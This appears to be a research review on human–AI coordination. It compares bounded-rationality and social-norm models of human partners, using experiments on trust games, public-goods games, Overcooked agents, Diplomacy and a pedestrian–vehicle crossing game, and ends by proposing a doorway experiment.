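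Waiting at the red light is the clearest case of rule-following, since people kept waiting after answering questions about the cost and trying the task. The drop in giving when dictators can also take looks more like a change of rule than an error, although people may apply that rule mainly in experiments. Rejected offers come next, because they persist at stakes that should have eliminated random mistakes. People do accept such offers when the sum is large enough, so they will break the rule behind the rejections for enough money.

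Researchers still disagree about why some people keep contributing after many rounds, and why some contribute to a computer while knowing what it costs them. The same contribution could come from concern for others, a habit of matching what others give, or a remaining misunderstanding. Comparing play with humans to play with computers can separate these explanations only if people stop following their social norms when they play with a machine.

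## Whether people apply their norms to machines

A robot can learn norms by watching how people treat each other, but these norms will help it only if people apply them to robots too. Suppose the robot at the doorway has the load and the person's hands are empty. If the person applies the load rule to the robot, they go with probability 0.1, so the robot should go, and it earns 8 on average. If the person thinks the rule covers only people and is sure the robot will stop, they go with probability 0.88, and a robot that goes earns −7.6 on average. With these numbers, the robot should go only if it is at least 70% sure that people extend the rule to robots.

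Most of the evidence comes from online experiments in which researchers tell some participants that the other party is a machine. The results depend a good deal on what the machine stands to gain or lose.

### When the label makes no difference

Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, used a task much like waiting at the red light. Each of 977 Americans watched 20 coins, worth 10 cents each, disappear from a screen at one per second. They could press a button at any time and keep the rest. The rule was to press it only after a minus sign turned into a plus. That took 12 seconds, so following the rule cost at least $1.20 of a possible $2. Half the participants read that another online worker had chosen the rule, and half that ChatGPT had. Both statements had some basis, because when the researchers had earlier asked whether to impose the rule, 28% of workers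 answered yes, as did ChatGPT in 45 of 100 separate chats.

In the experiment, 64.3% of people followed the rule from ChatGPT and 63.9% followed the one from a person. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 percentage points. The study therefore rules out a large effect of who chose the rule, but not an effect of three or four points.

A noisy-rational person would also ignore who wrote the rule, because the payoffs are the same either way. But as at the red light, noise alone can't explain why most people complied. Still, they may not have been applying a norm to a machine, since nobody had to give ChatGPT anything or trust it to do anything. They may instead have been following a norm among people that stated rules should be obeyed, whoever wrote them. Participants also said what they would do if various shares of other people disapproved of breaking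 the rule. As disapproval rose, compliance rose from 44% to 74% for ChatGPT's rule and from 44% to 80% for the person's.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) analysed the choices of 236 people who played ten rounds of a public-goods game in groups of three people and one simple program. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and the game multiplied the total contribution by 1.5 and divided it equally among all four. The program contributed everything, contributed nothing or matched the group's previous average. The researchers told some groups that the program was a human and others that it was an AI.

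Contributions started at about 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40 under both labels. The AI label changed contributions by an estimated −0.4 tokens (90% confidence interval: −3.75 to 2.95). The label also had no detectable effect on which contributions people considered appropriate, or on whether they cooperated in a single prisoner's dilemma afterwards. About a fifth of participants doubted what they had been told about the group, but excluding them didn't change the conclusion.

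Mutzner and colleagues count the two conditions as equivalent because the interval for the difference between them stayed within 5 tokens of zero, a limit they had not preregistered. Five tokens is 5% of what each player had, but about 12% of what groups typically gave. The interval is probably somewhat too narrow, because the statistical model allowed for differences between individuals but not between groups, whose members influence one another.

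The game could also have hidden an effect. Players saw only the group's total, and they contributed about as much with a program that gave everything as with one that gave nothing. If the fourth player's behaviour mattered so little, its label was unlikely to matter much. Two-thirds of the benefit that a contribution brought to others went to the two other people, so a player could not give less to the AI without also giving less to them. Some players may also have contributed out of confusion, as in earlier public-goods games, and a confused player has no reason to care about the label. Mutzner and colleagues limit their conclusion to groups with anonymous, combined feedback.

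### Exploiting a cooperative machine

People behave differently when only the machine loses. In the trust game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can give each player 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) had Americans play this and other games with either a person or an AI. The project included nine experiments, according to a NOMIS Foundation summary. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games in Japan. The AI was a program that cooperated as often as people in the same role had, and participants read that it was being developed to care about outcomes much as people do.

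| Share who cooperated | US, with a person | US, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

The Americans trusted the AI as much as they trusted people, but were much less likely to return its cooperation than a person's. Expectations about what the AI would do can't explain this difference, because the AI had already cooperated by the time they chose.

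A noisy-rational person who wants only points should take the 100 more than half the time. The Americans who played with an AI did so, which fits a β of about 0.022 per point. Most of those who played with a person did not take the 100. With the same β, the model reproduces that result only if treating the person well is worth about 80 points to the player. Self-interest and noise are therefore enough to describe how these Americans treated the AI, but not how they treated one another. *The art of compensation* cites a review of more than 90 experiments with computer players, which similarly found that people acted more selfishly, and so closer to the standard rational model, when some players were artificial. The simplest optimising model may therefore describe people working with robots better than people dealing with each other.

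That doesn't show that people leave machines out of their norms of fairness. No person received the AI's points, and the researchers never suggested that anyone would, so someone who cares about other people's earnings would have no reason to leave 70 points to a program. The Americans also felt less guilty about exploiting the AI than about exploiting a person (average ratings of 0.7 and 1.5 on a scale from 0 to 6), as one would expect if they thought exploiting the AI harmed nobody.

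In Japan the gap was much smaller. The difference between the countries is clear for second players in the trust game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Karpus and colleagues calculate that their Japanese sample had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed, so exploitation may be weaker in Japan but not absent. Japanese participants who exploited the AI reported more guilt than Americans who did (2.5 against 0.7). The researchers suggest that people in Japan may be more inclined to think that robots have feelings, but they treat this as speculation.

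Noise can't explain the difference between the countries unless it also varies with the type of partner. A supporter of bounded rationality would have to say Japanese participants valued the AI's points more than Americans did. Norm theorists can say the two countries have different rules about machines, but they could have said the same if the Americans had been kinder to the AI. The researchers preregistered two competing predictions, that exploitation would be lower in Japan and that it would be equal in both countries. The data predate ChatGPT, and attitudes may have changed since.

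In *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, LMU's press release on the 2021 study, senior author Ophelia Deroy warned that people will use a robot for their own ends once they realise it will cooperate whatever they do. The AI in the study didn't always cooperate, so the study couldn't test this directly. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports a closer test with real language models. Participants knew whether each partner was a person or an AI, and they exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds. They cooperated about as much with agents designed to be fair as with people, but less with selfish agents or those that always cooperated.

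This result fits conditional norm-following if people thought the fair agents expected something in return and the always-cooperative ones didn't. It also suggests a risk for a doorway robot that stops for everyone. The robot avoids collisions, but people may learn that they never have to let it through.

### What people owe machines and expect of them

In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 7,917 people on following and enforcing a sharing norm. In their game, a helper has money and can split it equally with a beneficiary who has none. If the helper doesn't share, a punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to take away half of the helper's. Another player, the trustor, then decides how much to send to the helper or the punisher. The amount triples, and the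 recipient chooses how much to return.

| | Person helps person | Person helps bot | Bot helps person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human helpers who shared | 86% | 59% | – |
| Punishers who acted if the helper didn't share | 48% | 27% | 42% |
| Extra trust earned by sharing, in percentage points | 54 | 36 | 45 |

People shared less with bots than with other people, and punishers were more lenient towards those who refused to share with a bot. But when a bot refused to share with a person, people punished it about as often as they punished a person who did the same, and the 6-point difference was not statistically significant. Participants therefore held bots to the sharing norm more firmly than they held people to it when a bot was in need.

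Bounded rationality explains some of this. Trustors sent 63% of their money to people who had shared with a bot and 27% to people who hadn't, so a self-interested helper could have a reason to share. That reason would be stronger with a human beneficiary, where the figures were 68% and 14%. But this doesn't explain why trustors cared about the sharing. When helpers explained their decisions, 47% mentioned principles such as morality if the beneficiary was human, compared with 21% if it was a bot.

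Makovi and colleagues think that people are partly unsure what others consider right. Participants underestimated how many others thought that helpers should share. When the researchers told trustors that most people held this view, bots earned more trust by sharing with people in one study, and people earned more trust by sharing with bots in another. Neither study found both effects, and the analyses included only trustors who believed the message, so the evidence is suggestive at best. If it holds up, it would support Bicchieri's account, in which people's behaviour depends on what they think others approve of.

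Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked about the norms directly in two preregistered experiments, using Krupka and Weber's matching method. In the first, 1,153 people in the UK rated every way of dividing £10 in whole pounds in a dictator game. The dictator was either a person or a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

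People rated an equal split the most appropriate choice for both, but they rated the language model's decision lower for eight of the eleven divisions, including the equal split. The money was the same, so some of them may have objected to the delegation itself. The differences were small, at most 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of the distance between neighbouring answers.

In the second experiment, 1,505 people in the US rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. The researchers had expected people to find it more acceptable to reject a language model's offer than a person's, especially if the offer was low. They found a reliable difference only for generous offers, which gave the other side 6 or more out of 10. Whether a person or a language model did the rejecting also made no significant difference, so people seemed willing to let a machine enforce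 fairness on someone's behalf.

A bounded-rationality theorist could object that optimisers care about payoffs, and these are ratings. The ratings matter to an agent only if they change what people do, and Krupka and Weber's formula roughly estimates how much they might. With the earlier numbers, a person with a load goes with probability 0.90 when they rate going at +1 and waiting at −1. If facing a robot moved both ratings 0.2 closer to zero, the probability would fall to 0.83, and the robot should still wait. The ratings would have to shrink to about a tenth of their original size before going became the better choice for the robot.

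### Comparing the experiments

| Study | What people did | Who gained from the machine's earnings | What the machine was | Country | Difference from a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | Followed or broke a costly rule | It earned nothing | ChatGPT, named as the rule's author | US | None detected |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Contributed to a shared project | Nobody named | Scripted program with a label | Mixed, online | None detected |
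| Karpus and colleagues | Returned or exploited cooperation | Nobody | Program that matched human cooperation rates | US, Japan | Much less cooperation in the US, no clear drop in Japan |
| Makovi and colleagues | Shared, punished and trusted | Nobody named | Player identified as a bot | US | Less sharing with bots |
| Niszczota and Antoniou | Rated offers and rejections | The person it acted for | Language model described in words | UK, US | Lower ratings for most of its offers |

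Whether people apply their usual norms to machines seems to depend most on the task. People kept to these norms when breaking them would also have affected other people, or when the norm was to obey a stated rule, but relaxed them when only a machine would have benefited. Mutzner and colleagues describe later work by Makovi and others that fits this pattern. People cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines, and only a combination of rewards and punishments eliminated the difference.

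A delivery robot works for somebody, so experiments in which nobody gains from the machine's earnings may exaggerate how badly people would treat it. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its earnings determined another person's pay. But a human beneficiary doesn't always make people treat a machine as well as they treat each other. Suri and colleagues describe experiments by Dvorak and others in which ChatGPT acted on behalf of participants in several games. Fairness, trust and cooperation were lower than between people, and so was success at coordination, which a person and a robot need when they meet at a doorway.

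Most of these studies used a label or a simple program instead of a working AI system. This method keeps the partner's behaviour constant, so any difference in how people respond comes from what they believe about the partner. But it can't show how people respond once they notice that a machine behaves differently from a person, as most robots do.

### Norms for particular roles

People may not apply the same norms to all machines. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) proposes that the norms depend on the AI system's role, such as assistant, tutor, mental health provider or romantic partner. Among people, a boss may give an employee orders, but not vice versa. Similarly, an AI tutor could be entitled to assign work to a student, while an AI assistant that assigned work to its user would seem to be overstepping.

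Machines may also lack features that a norm depends on. The paper mentions that AI systems don't get tired and lack conscious experience. One reason to let a person carrying a load through a doorway first is that carrying things is tiring, but that reason doesn't apply to a robot. Someone who understood the rule this way could follow it faithfully with people and still ignore it with robots.

The proposal is an analysis rather than an experiment, but it fits some of the results. Participants more readily accepted a language model that rejected offers on someone's behalf than one that divided the money. In the public-goods study, people who had played with the supposed AI contributed as much as the other participants but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate.

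Researchers could test the proposal at a doorway by introducing the same robot, with the same load, to some people as their assistant and to others as their supervisor. They would tell everyone who the delivery is for and that the robot always stops for people. A noisy-rational person who cares only about the shared reward would go rather than wait with probability 0.88 in both cases. If more people waited for the supervisor than for the assistant, the robot's role would have affected which norm they applied, or at least how much they cared about breaking it.

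## Agents built on each model and tested with people

Most of the machines in those experiments were labels or simple scripts. Other researchers have built a theory of people into an agent that plans, then measured how well the agent works with human partners. Nearly all of these studies compared one model of people as limited optimisers with another, or a norm-based agent with an agent that had no particular theory of people. The results are therefore better evidence that each theory can help than that either one helps more.

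### A robot that expects caution

In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues gave a robot arm a partner model based on prospect theory and compared it with a noisy-rational one. The robot and a person stacked five cups into either a stable tower worth 20 points or an unstable tower worth 105 points that collapsed 80% of the time. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, so a noisy-rational person should choose it at least half the time.

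Of 50 people who answered online, 84% chose the stable tower. In the laboratory, ten people practised with both versions of the robot and then built one tower with each, choosing the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisy-rational robot often reached for a cup that the person wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and felt they had worked more efficiently. The arm also travelled a shorter distance because it had fewer clashes to plan around. People's preference for the risk-aware robot just missed statistical significance (p < .07).

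Ten people is a small sample, and six of them had used the robot before. The difference in the arm's travel also falls slightly short of the usual two-sided significance threshold (t = 2.24, where 2.26 is needed). But the comparison isolates the effect of the partner model, because nothing else changed. The choice of model made a difference because the two models predicted different towers, which led the robot to reach for different cups.

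It is less clear that prospect theory would have predicted these choices in advance. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, the unstable tower is worth 0.26 × 105^0.88, or 15.7, and the stable one 20^0.88, or 14.0. The theory's standard version therefore predicts that people will choose the unstable tower, but most chose the stable one. Kwon and colleagues fitted the model to people's choices in this task and measured its accuracy on the same choices, which favours the model with more adjustable numbers. A smaller test with 17 people is more convincing, because the researchers fitted both models to each person's route through one maze and then predicted that person's route through another. The risk-aware model was more accurate (p < .05).

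They also asked 30 people to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light meant a $500 ticket, and stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. Most people stopped even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although accelerating was better on average. In the fitted model, people did this because they overestimated the chance of a red light and undervalued the gain from running it.

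However, drivers also learn a rule about stopping for yellow lights that the payoffs don't account for. If people were following that rule, they would give it up for enough money, because they chose the better action 93% of the time when the payoffs were far apart. No such rule applies to stacking cups, so the cup experiment is better evidence about attitudes to risk.

### Partners with goals of their own

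*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a remedy for the agent that spoiled tomato soup. The method starts with a list of events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup, and gives each event a random weight. For each set of weights, it trains a pair of agents, one that pursues the weighted events and one that pursues the game's score. It keeps the most varied agents of the first kind, adds partners that pursue the score, and trains a final agent with this pool of 36 partners.

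Sixty volunteers, divided among five kitchens, played with this agent and three others, including one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. The other agents had trained with partners that all pursued the game's score. The volunteers first played freely and rated helpfulness, and they ranked the new agent clearly ahead of the others. The researchers then asked them to score as highly as possible. The new agent did about as well as the others in two simple kitchens and better in Counter Circuit. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, it averaged 383 points, compared with 317 to 324 for the others. In the kitchen with distant tomatoes, it correctly added tomatoes to a partly filled pot an average of 1.4 times, and the other agents never did.

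This is good evidence that an agent should prepare for partners who don't pursue the stated reward. It is weaker evidence for bounded rationality, because someone who prefers tomatoes needn't lack memory or foresight. The researchers prove that for any fixed way of playing, some hidden reward can produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly showed that any behaviour fits a person who wants to do exactly what they do. A hidden reward for putting onions on the counter could represent a taste, a habit or a kitchen rule.

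### Partners who interpret the agent's moves

A person may also change course after seeing what the agent seems to be doing. Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, built this into a partner model. In their game, a person and an agent moved around a 64-square grid and scored if both reached the same shape, either a star or a triangle, without colliding. They couldn't communicate. As at the doorway, there were two good joint plans, and the rules didn't favour either.

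The model is a version of level-k reasoning. It assumes that the person watches the agent and updates a belief about its goal g:

belief in g ∝ prior belief in g × P(first move | g) × P(second move | g) × …

The researchers took these probabilities from a network trained to imitate people who had been told which goal to reach, whereas standard level-k models would take them from a perfect player. The network correctly predicted 79% of moves by players who weren't in its training data, while a model based on taking a shortest route predicted 45%. The gap may exaggerate people's mistakes, because a grid often has several equally short routes and a person may have taken a different one from the model's.

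The researchers then trained one agent with a simulated partner that updated its beliefs this way, and another with a partner that played like the recorded people but paid no attention to the agent. In simulations, each kind of partner scored highest with the agent trained for it:

| Simulated partner | Agent trained with imitation model | Agent trained with belief model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the agent's moves | 0.63 | 0.58 |
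| Infers the agent's goal | 0.66 | 0.77 |

If real people ignored the agent, the belief model should have hurt its performance. The researchers randomly assigned each of 400 people to play 30 games with one of five agents. The agent with the belief model scored highest, significantly higher than the agent with the imitation model (p < .0001). The agent with the imitation model did about as well as one trained by Fictitious Co-Play, and both beat the agent trained by self-play.

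Of the studies of limited optimisers, this one gives the strongest evidence of a benefit to real teams, because it combines a large sample, random assignment and a measure of joint success. The benefit is surprising in one respect, because people in another experiment were poor at working out an agent's goal. The 300 participants watched recorded moves and identified an ordinary agent's goal only 55% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They did much better when the researchers had trained the agent to make its goal easy to infer. The belief model may therefore have helped by leading the agent to commit early and visibly, which would also help a partner who follows the rule of joining whoever has committed first.

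In *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez also used level-k reasoning but found no benefit. Their participants played a medic or a firefighter choosing between two rooms in a burning building, and an agent played the other role. In some trials one room was best whatever the partner did, in others the pair had to choose the same room, and in others they had to split up.

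The partner model assumes that people estimate a room's value by averaging remembered outcomes, with more weight on recent experiences and on similar rooms. One agent chose rooms this way and ignored its partner. A second agent expected its partner to choose this way and picked the room that best complemented the choice it expected. In simulations, teams with one agent of each kind did best, especially when the rescuers had to split up.

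The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed data from 194. On a scale from 0 to 1, teams averaged 0.65 with the first agent and 0.64 with the second. Teams scored 0.54 with a random partner and 0.86 with an optimal one, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The similar scores for the two agents are more striking because the researchers had hidden the partner's choices from people, so nobody could reason about the agent, as the second agent's design assumed.

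The memory model's default settings were wrong for these people, and it predicted at most 65% of their choices. When Seow and colleagues fitted it to each person, accuracy reached 80% within 15 trials, and in a later simulation the fitted version recovered some of the expected advantage. Incentives may also have contributed. People's bonuses depended only on trials where one room was best regardless, so they had less reason to choose carefully in the trials that needed coordination.

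The default settings come from work on other tasks, so this experiment is a modest test of whether people's limits carry over between tasks. With average settings, they carried over poorly. Yu and colleagues had about 136,000 recorded moves from their own game to train on, and knowing the general form of people's limits did not make up for lacking data about the people themselves.

### Learning and using a convention

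An agent can also learn a group's rule without a theory of why people follow it. In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) treated a group's convention as one of several possible equilibria. Their agent trained by self-play but was also rewarded for matching a small sample of the group's behaviour. For example, a robot could practise walking through doorways with copies of itself and learn from a few recordings that people carrying loads go first.

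They tested this in simulations of traffic, communication and team coordination. A small sample made the agent much more likely to settle on the group's convention, including in a task where ordinary self-play very rarely led to it. The groups were made up of artificial agents, so the study shows that the method can identify an existing convention, but not how well it works with people, who follow their conventions less consistently.

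Language models' training data presumably describes many conventions, but the models don't always follow them. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 play a game in which each player prefers a different option but both would rather match than not. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 tended to keep choosing its own preferred option, even with a partner that alternated. It could predict the alternation when asked, but didn't act on the prediction. Prompting it to predict the other player's move before choosing its own helped it alternate. This prompt also improved coordination with human partners in an experiment with nearly 200 people.

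In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on a larger scale. They built 550 simulated scenes in which a planner could reach an everyday goal either by following a social norm or by breaking it. For example, it could cross a road at the crosswalk or somewhere else. The instructions gave the goal without mentioning the norm. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro each acted as the planner in every scene, for a total of 1,650 trials. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%, so in at least 42.7% they reached the goal while breaking the norm.

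Compliance rose when the researchers named a broad category, such as traffic rules, and rose further when they stated the specific rule. With Gemini 3 Pro, describing the relevant objects and positions in words helped more than supplying five general norms from a large collection. The planner's main difficulty was therefore detecting that a norm applied. A doorway robot with the same weakness might have the rule that people with loads go first, but fail to apply it to someone carrying a box.

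No people took part in this study. Zhao and colleagues chose the norm for each scene and scored the plans by fixed rules, so they measured how well the plans matched their own judgement of what was appropriate. An agent that scored well might still misjudge what the people it works with expect.

### Planning that starts from human habits

The largest tests of an agent that combines calculation with a human default have used the board game Diplomacy. Its seven players give orders at the same time and need one another's support, but only one can win.

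*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that uses the formula with a default. The default probabilities come from a model that imitates recorded human games. The agent assumes that β varies among players and uses a high β for its own moves, so it can depart from human habits when the gain is large, while predicting that people will stay closer to them.

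In a tournament of 200 games without messages, 62 people played alongside two versions of the agent. Both versions scored higher on average than every person who played more than two games. In the same year, Meta tested an agent called Cicero in 40 games with 82 people. Cicero exchanged messages with the other players, used the same kind of anchor in its planning, and scored more than twice the human average.

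These results show that the combined formula can work well with real people in a complicated task. We can't tell from them what the default contains, because a model that imitates people copies their rules, habits and shared mistakes alike. Players win at Diplomacy partly at one another's expense, so a high score doesn't mean the agent was good for its partners.

### The pedestrian and vehicle study

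*Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University, reports the most direct test of a norm-based agent. It uses a game that resembles the doorway but has continuous movement. One player controls a pedestrian and the other a vehicle, and their straight paths cross. Each can speed up, slow down or hold their speed. Both start with 50 points and lose about 17 for each second they spend changing speed, until the 50 are gone. The first to cross gains another 50. If they collide, the vehicle's score becomes −100 and the pedestrian's −150. A pair can therefore earn up to 150 points between them, while a collision leaves them with −250.

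The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people, who played in groups of three and never knew who their partner was. A third of each person's games were with a simple program. The researchers then sorted the games between people by the pair's combined score and looked for what separated good games from bad ones. They found three principles, which they call social norms:

| Principle | How the researchers measured it | What the agent was to do |
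|---|---|---|
| Outcome predictability | Uncertainty about the outcome, added up over the game; usually below 5.27 in good games | Act decisively if the total passes 5.27 |
| Value alignment | An angle for each player, from 0° (selfish) to 90° (yielding); the two add up to about 90° in good games | Speed up if both are yielding, slow down if both are pushing ahead |
| Advantage awareness | Starting positions and speeds, and the unequal collision penalties | Speed up early if better placed; later, be assertive as the vehicle and yield as the pedestrian |

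For the first measure, a neural network trained on the recorded games estimates the probabilities of three outcomes at each moment: the pedestrian crosses first, the vehicle does, or they collide. The uncertainty is

h = −Σ p × log₂ p

which is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. In the best games, h fell quickly because one player yielded early. Before collisions, it stayed high until late in the game.

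The researchers wrote the principles into prompts for five small language models and tested them on 6,924 moments from the recordings. With a basic prompt, three of the models took greater collision risks than people but crossed first no more often. A prompt that told them to fear collisions made them safer but too cautious. The prompt to infer intentions, which had helped GPT-4 alternate, made little difference. With the norm prompt, the same three models took lower risks than people and crossed first about as often.

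The language models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to copy the choices of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each prompt. Then 24 new people each played 72 games, 18 with each of the four networks. The total score with the norm-prompted agent was 12% higher than with the risk-averse one, 51% higher than with the intention-inferring one and 43% higher than that of human pairs. It was nearly four times the total with the basic agent. Combining these percentages with the individual scores in the paper's supplement gives approximate points per game:

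| Person's partner | Partner's points | Person's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-prompted agent | 51 | 68 | 119 |
| Risk-averse agent | 46 | 60 | 106 |
| Intention-inferring agent | 47 | 32 | 79 |
| Basic agent | 21 | 10 | 31 |
| Another person (earlier experiment) | 41.5 | 41.5 | 83 |

The norm-prompted agent's human partners gained even more than the agent did, so it didn't succeed at their expense. The intention-inferring agent earned almost as much as the norm-prompted agent, but its partners earned less than half as much as those of the norm-prompted agent.

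### What the score differences can support

The comparison with human pairs is weaker than it looks from the 43% figure, because its baseline comes from the earlier 96 people, not from the 24 who played with the agents. Group averages in the earlier experiment ranged from 13 to 64 points per person. The best group earned about 128 points per pair, more than people earned with the norm-prompted agent. With that much variation, a sample of 24 could differ from the earlier one by chance. Yang and colleagues also paid the earlier players by rank, which gave each player some reason to want the others to score badly.

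Comparisons between the agents are safer because the same 24 people played with all four, although the researchers' test didn't use this pairing. The lead over the risk-averse agent is fairly small, at about 13 points per game. A collision leaves a pair 300 to 400 points worse off than a safe crossing, so three or four fewer collisions in every 100 games would account for the lead. Prompting the agent to be risk-averse about collisions had already achieved about 85% of the improvement over the basic prompt.

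Besides norms, the norm prompt gave the language model running figures for both players' angles and the accumulated uncertainty, along with the threshold of 5.27 taken from human games. The other prompts gave only positions, speeds and times. A fairer comparison would have given every model the same information and changed only the advice.

The researchers argue that agents need an explicit representation of norms, because networks that imitated the human games did worse than the norm-prompted agent when the agents played one another. But the norm-prompted agent was also an imitator, since the small network that played live had copied a language model. The language model had figures for angles and uncertainty, but the network received positions, speeds, times and its role, and never calculated those figures. This suggests that explicit norms help produce good examples, and that an agent may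 then learn from those examples without representing the norms explicitly.

In a further test, the researchers trained agents by trial and error, with and without rewards for following the principles. The norm-based version did best in games between agents. Its reward also counted the partner's expected gains and put twice as much weight on the risk of collision, so we can't tell from this test how much the norms contributed.

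### Are the three principles norms?

Value alignment is the least norm-like of the three because the angle represents how much weight a player puts on the other's payoff, which is a social preference rather than a rule.

The formula doesn't measure that weight directly either. It uses each player's average speed so far and their current speed, so a pedestrian who slows down out of fear of losing 150 points counts as generous. Let u₁ and u₂ be how far the two players' current speeds, after scaling, are above average. If each player's speed keeps its own scaling factor, their average speeds so far cancel out, leaving

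tan θ₁ × tan θ₂ = exp(−(u₁ + u₂))

The angles add up to 90° when this product is 1, which happens whenever u₁ + u₂ = 0. Two players heading for a collision at exactly average speed would meet that condition. In practice, the advice is to slow down when the pair is moving fast overall and speed up when it is moving slowly. This may be good advice, but it has little to do with shared values.

Predictability would help almost any partner, including a noisy-rational one. Advantage awareness is closer to a convention because it settles who goes first by a difference both players can see. When identical copies of an agent played each other, versions without this principle scored lower, since nothing led the copies to take different roles. Any rule for who goes first through a doorway fails for the same reason if it treats both people alike. But here too an optimiser might behave similarly, because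 a pedestrian who stands to lose more has more reason to yield, and a driver who realises this has more reason to go.

Yang and colleagues didn't ask players what they expected others to do or thought they should do, so the study can't show whether the principles are norms in Bicchieri's sense. They identified the principles by looking at which games scored well, and people can reach a high score for many reasons. The live players were told that they were in the same pairing scheme as the earlier participants, and none suspected otherwise, so their behaviour doesn't show how they would treat a partner they knew was a machine.

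The study provides no evidence that people are better modelled as rule-followers than as limited optimisers, because no rival agent had a bounded-rational partner model. The researchers could have fitted a noisy-rational or level-k model to the same 3,456 games and given its predictions to the same planner. The study does provide moderate evidence that this package of advice makes an agent a better partner than a prompt for caution does, and strong evidence that it works better than no advice.

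### A direct comparison

None of these studies fitted both kinds of partner model to the same data and tested them with the same planner and task. Kwon and colleagues came closest in design because they changed only the partner model, but both of their models represented the partner as an optimiser.

The doorway would suit a direct comparison of the partner models, because two models make the robot act differently only if p, the probability that the person goes, is above one third in one and below one third in the other.

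Researchers would begin by recording several hundred people as they play the doorway game with one another for money. Players see who is carrying a load and who arrived first, and the researchers vary the two independently. After choosing, players say how likely they thought the other party was to go, and earn a bonus for accuracy. A separate group rates how appropriate each action is, using Krupka and Weber's method. The researchers then fit four partner models to the same recordings:

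| Partner model | What it uses to predict the person | What the recordings determine |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded rationality | Payoffs, and the expectations people reported in that kind of encounter | β and the extra weight people give to collisions |
| Social norms | The load, the order of arrival and the appropriateness ratings | How often people comply, depending on whether they expect others to, and which rule wins a conflict |
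| Default formula | All of the above | β and the default probabilities |
| Imitation | All of the above | The weights of a neural network |

The optimiser in the first row may expect to be let through because of the load, since people's expectations can depend on a rule even if their goals don't. Leaving this out would bias the test in favour of norms, but including it means that the two theories often make the same prediction. With β at 0.2, the bounded-rational model puts p above one third whenever a person with a load thinks the robot is at least 56% likely to wait. The norm model also predicts that this person will go, so both robots wait and earn the same. The experiment therefore needs people with loads who doubt that the robot will wait.

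To create that doubt without deception, the researchers can show new participants a robot that repeats recorded choices and tell them that it stops half the time. The bounded-rational model then predicts that people with loads will go 27% of the time. Suppose the norm model, which already accounts for the robot's inconsistent compliance, predicts 90%. The researchers don't adjust either model after this point.

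A standard way to score predictions is to average the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what each person did. By this score, the norm model predicts better if more than 62% of people with loads go. But the robot earns more by waiting than by going if more than a third of them go. If half of them go, the bounded-rational model predicts people better, so researchers who measured only accuracy would recommend it. Yet the robot that uses it goes and earns an average of 0, while the norm-based robot waits and earns 5.

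Two further changes would test why people go. In one, the researchers would multiply the payoffs by five. In the other, only the robot would have a load and it would always stop, while the researchers would vary what participants read about whether other people think they should let the robot through. The researchers can run each condition with the partner described either as a person or as a robot, using the same recorded choices for both.

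Team reward has to be measured in a separate live stage, because people adapt to a robot once they see what it does. New participants would each play 20 encounters with one robot and see the result each time. The researchers would assign the robots at random, and every robot would update its predictions by the same method, so only the starting model would differ. Participants would not know which model their robot used. Afterwards, they would rate how predictable and considerate it was, how often it got in their way and whether they would choose it again. If people's average rewards have a standard deviation of 3 points, about 190 people per robot would give a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 1 point.

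| Measure | Result that would support bounded rationality | Result that would support social norms |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of people left out of the fitting | Few people with loads go when the robot stops half the time, and almost none at high stakes; others' opinions make no difference | Most people with loads go at both stakes; people give way more when they read that others think one should |
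| Team reward | The bounded-rational robot earns more over the 20 encounters | The norm-based robot earns more over the 20 encounters |
| Partners' ratings | People find the bounded-rational robot easier to work with | People prefer the norm-based robot, even if it earns the same |

The results would support combining the two theories if the default formula did best on all three measures and also beat both simpler models when fitted to few recordings. If the imitation model did much better than the others, that would mean both theories had left out something important. The researchers should repeat the fitting with recordings from 10, 50 and 250 people, because a theory is most useful to a designer who has little data.

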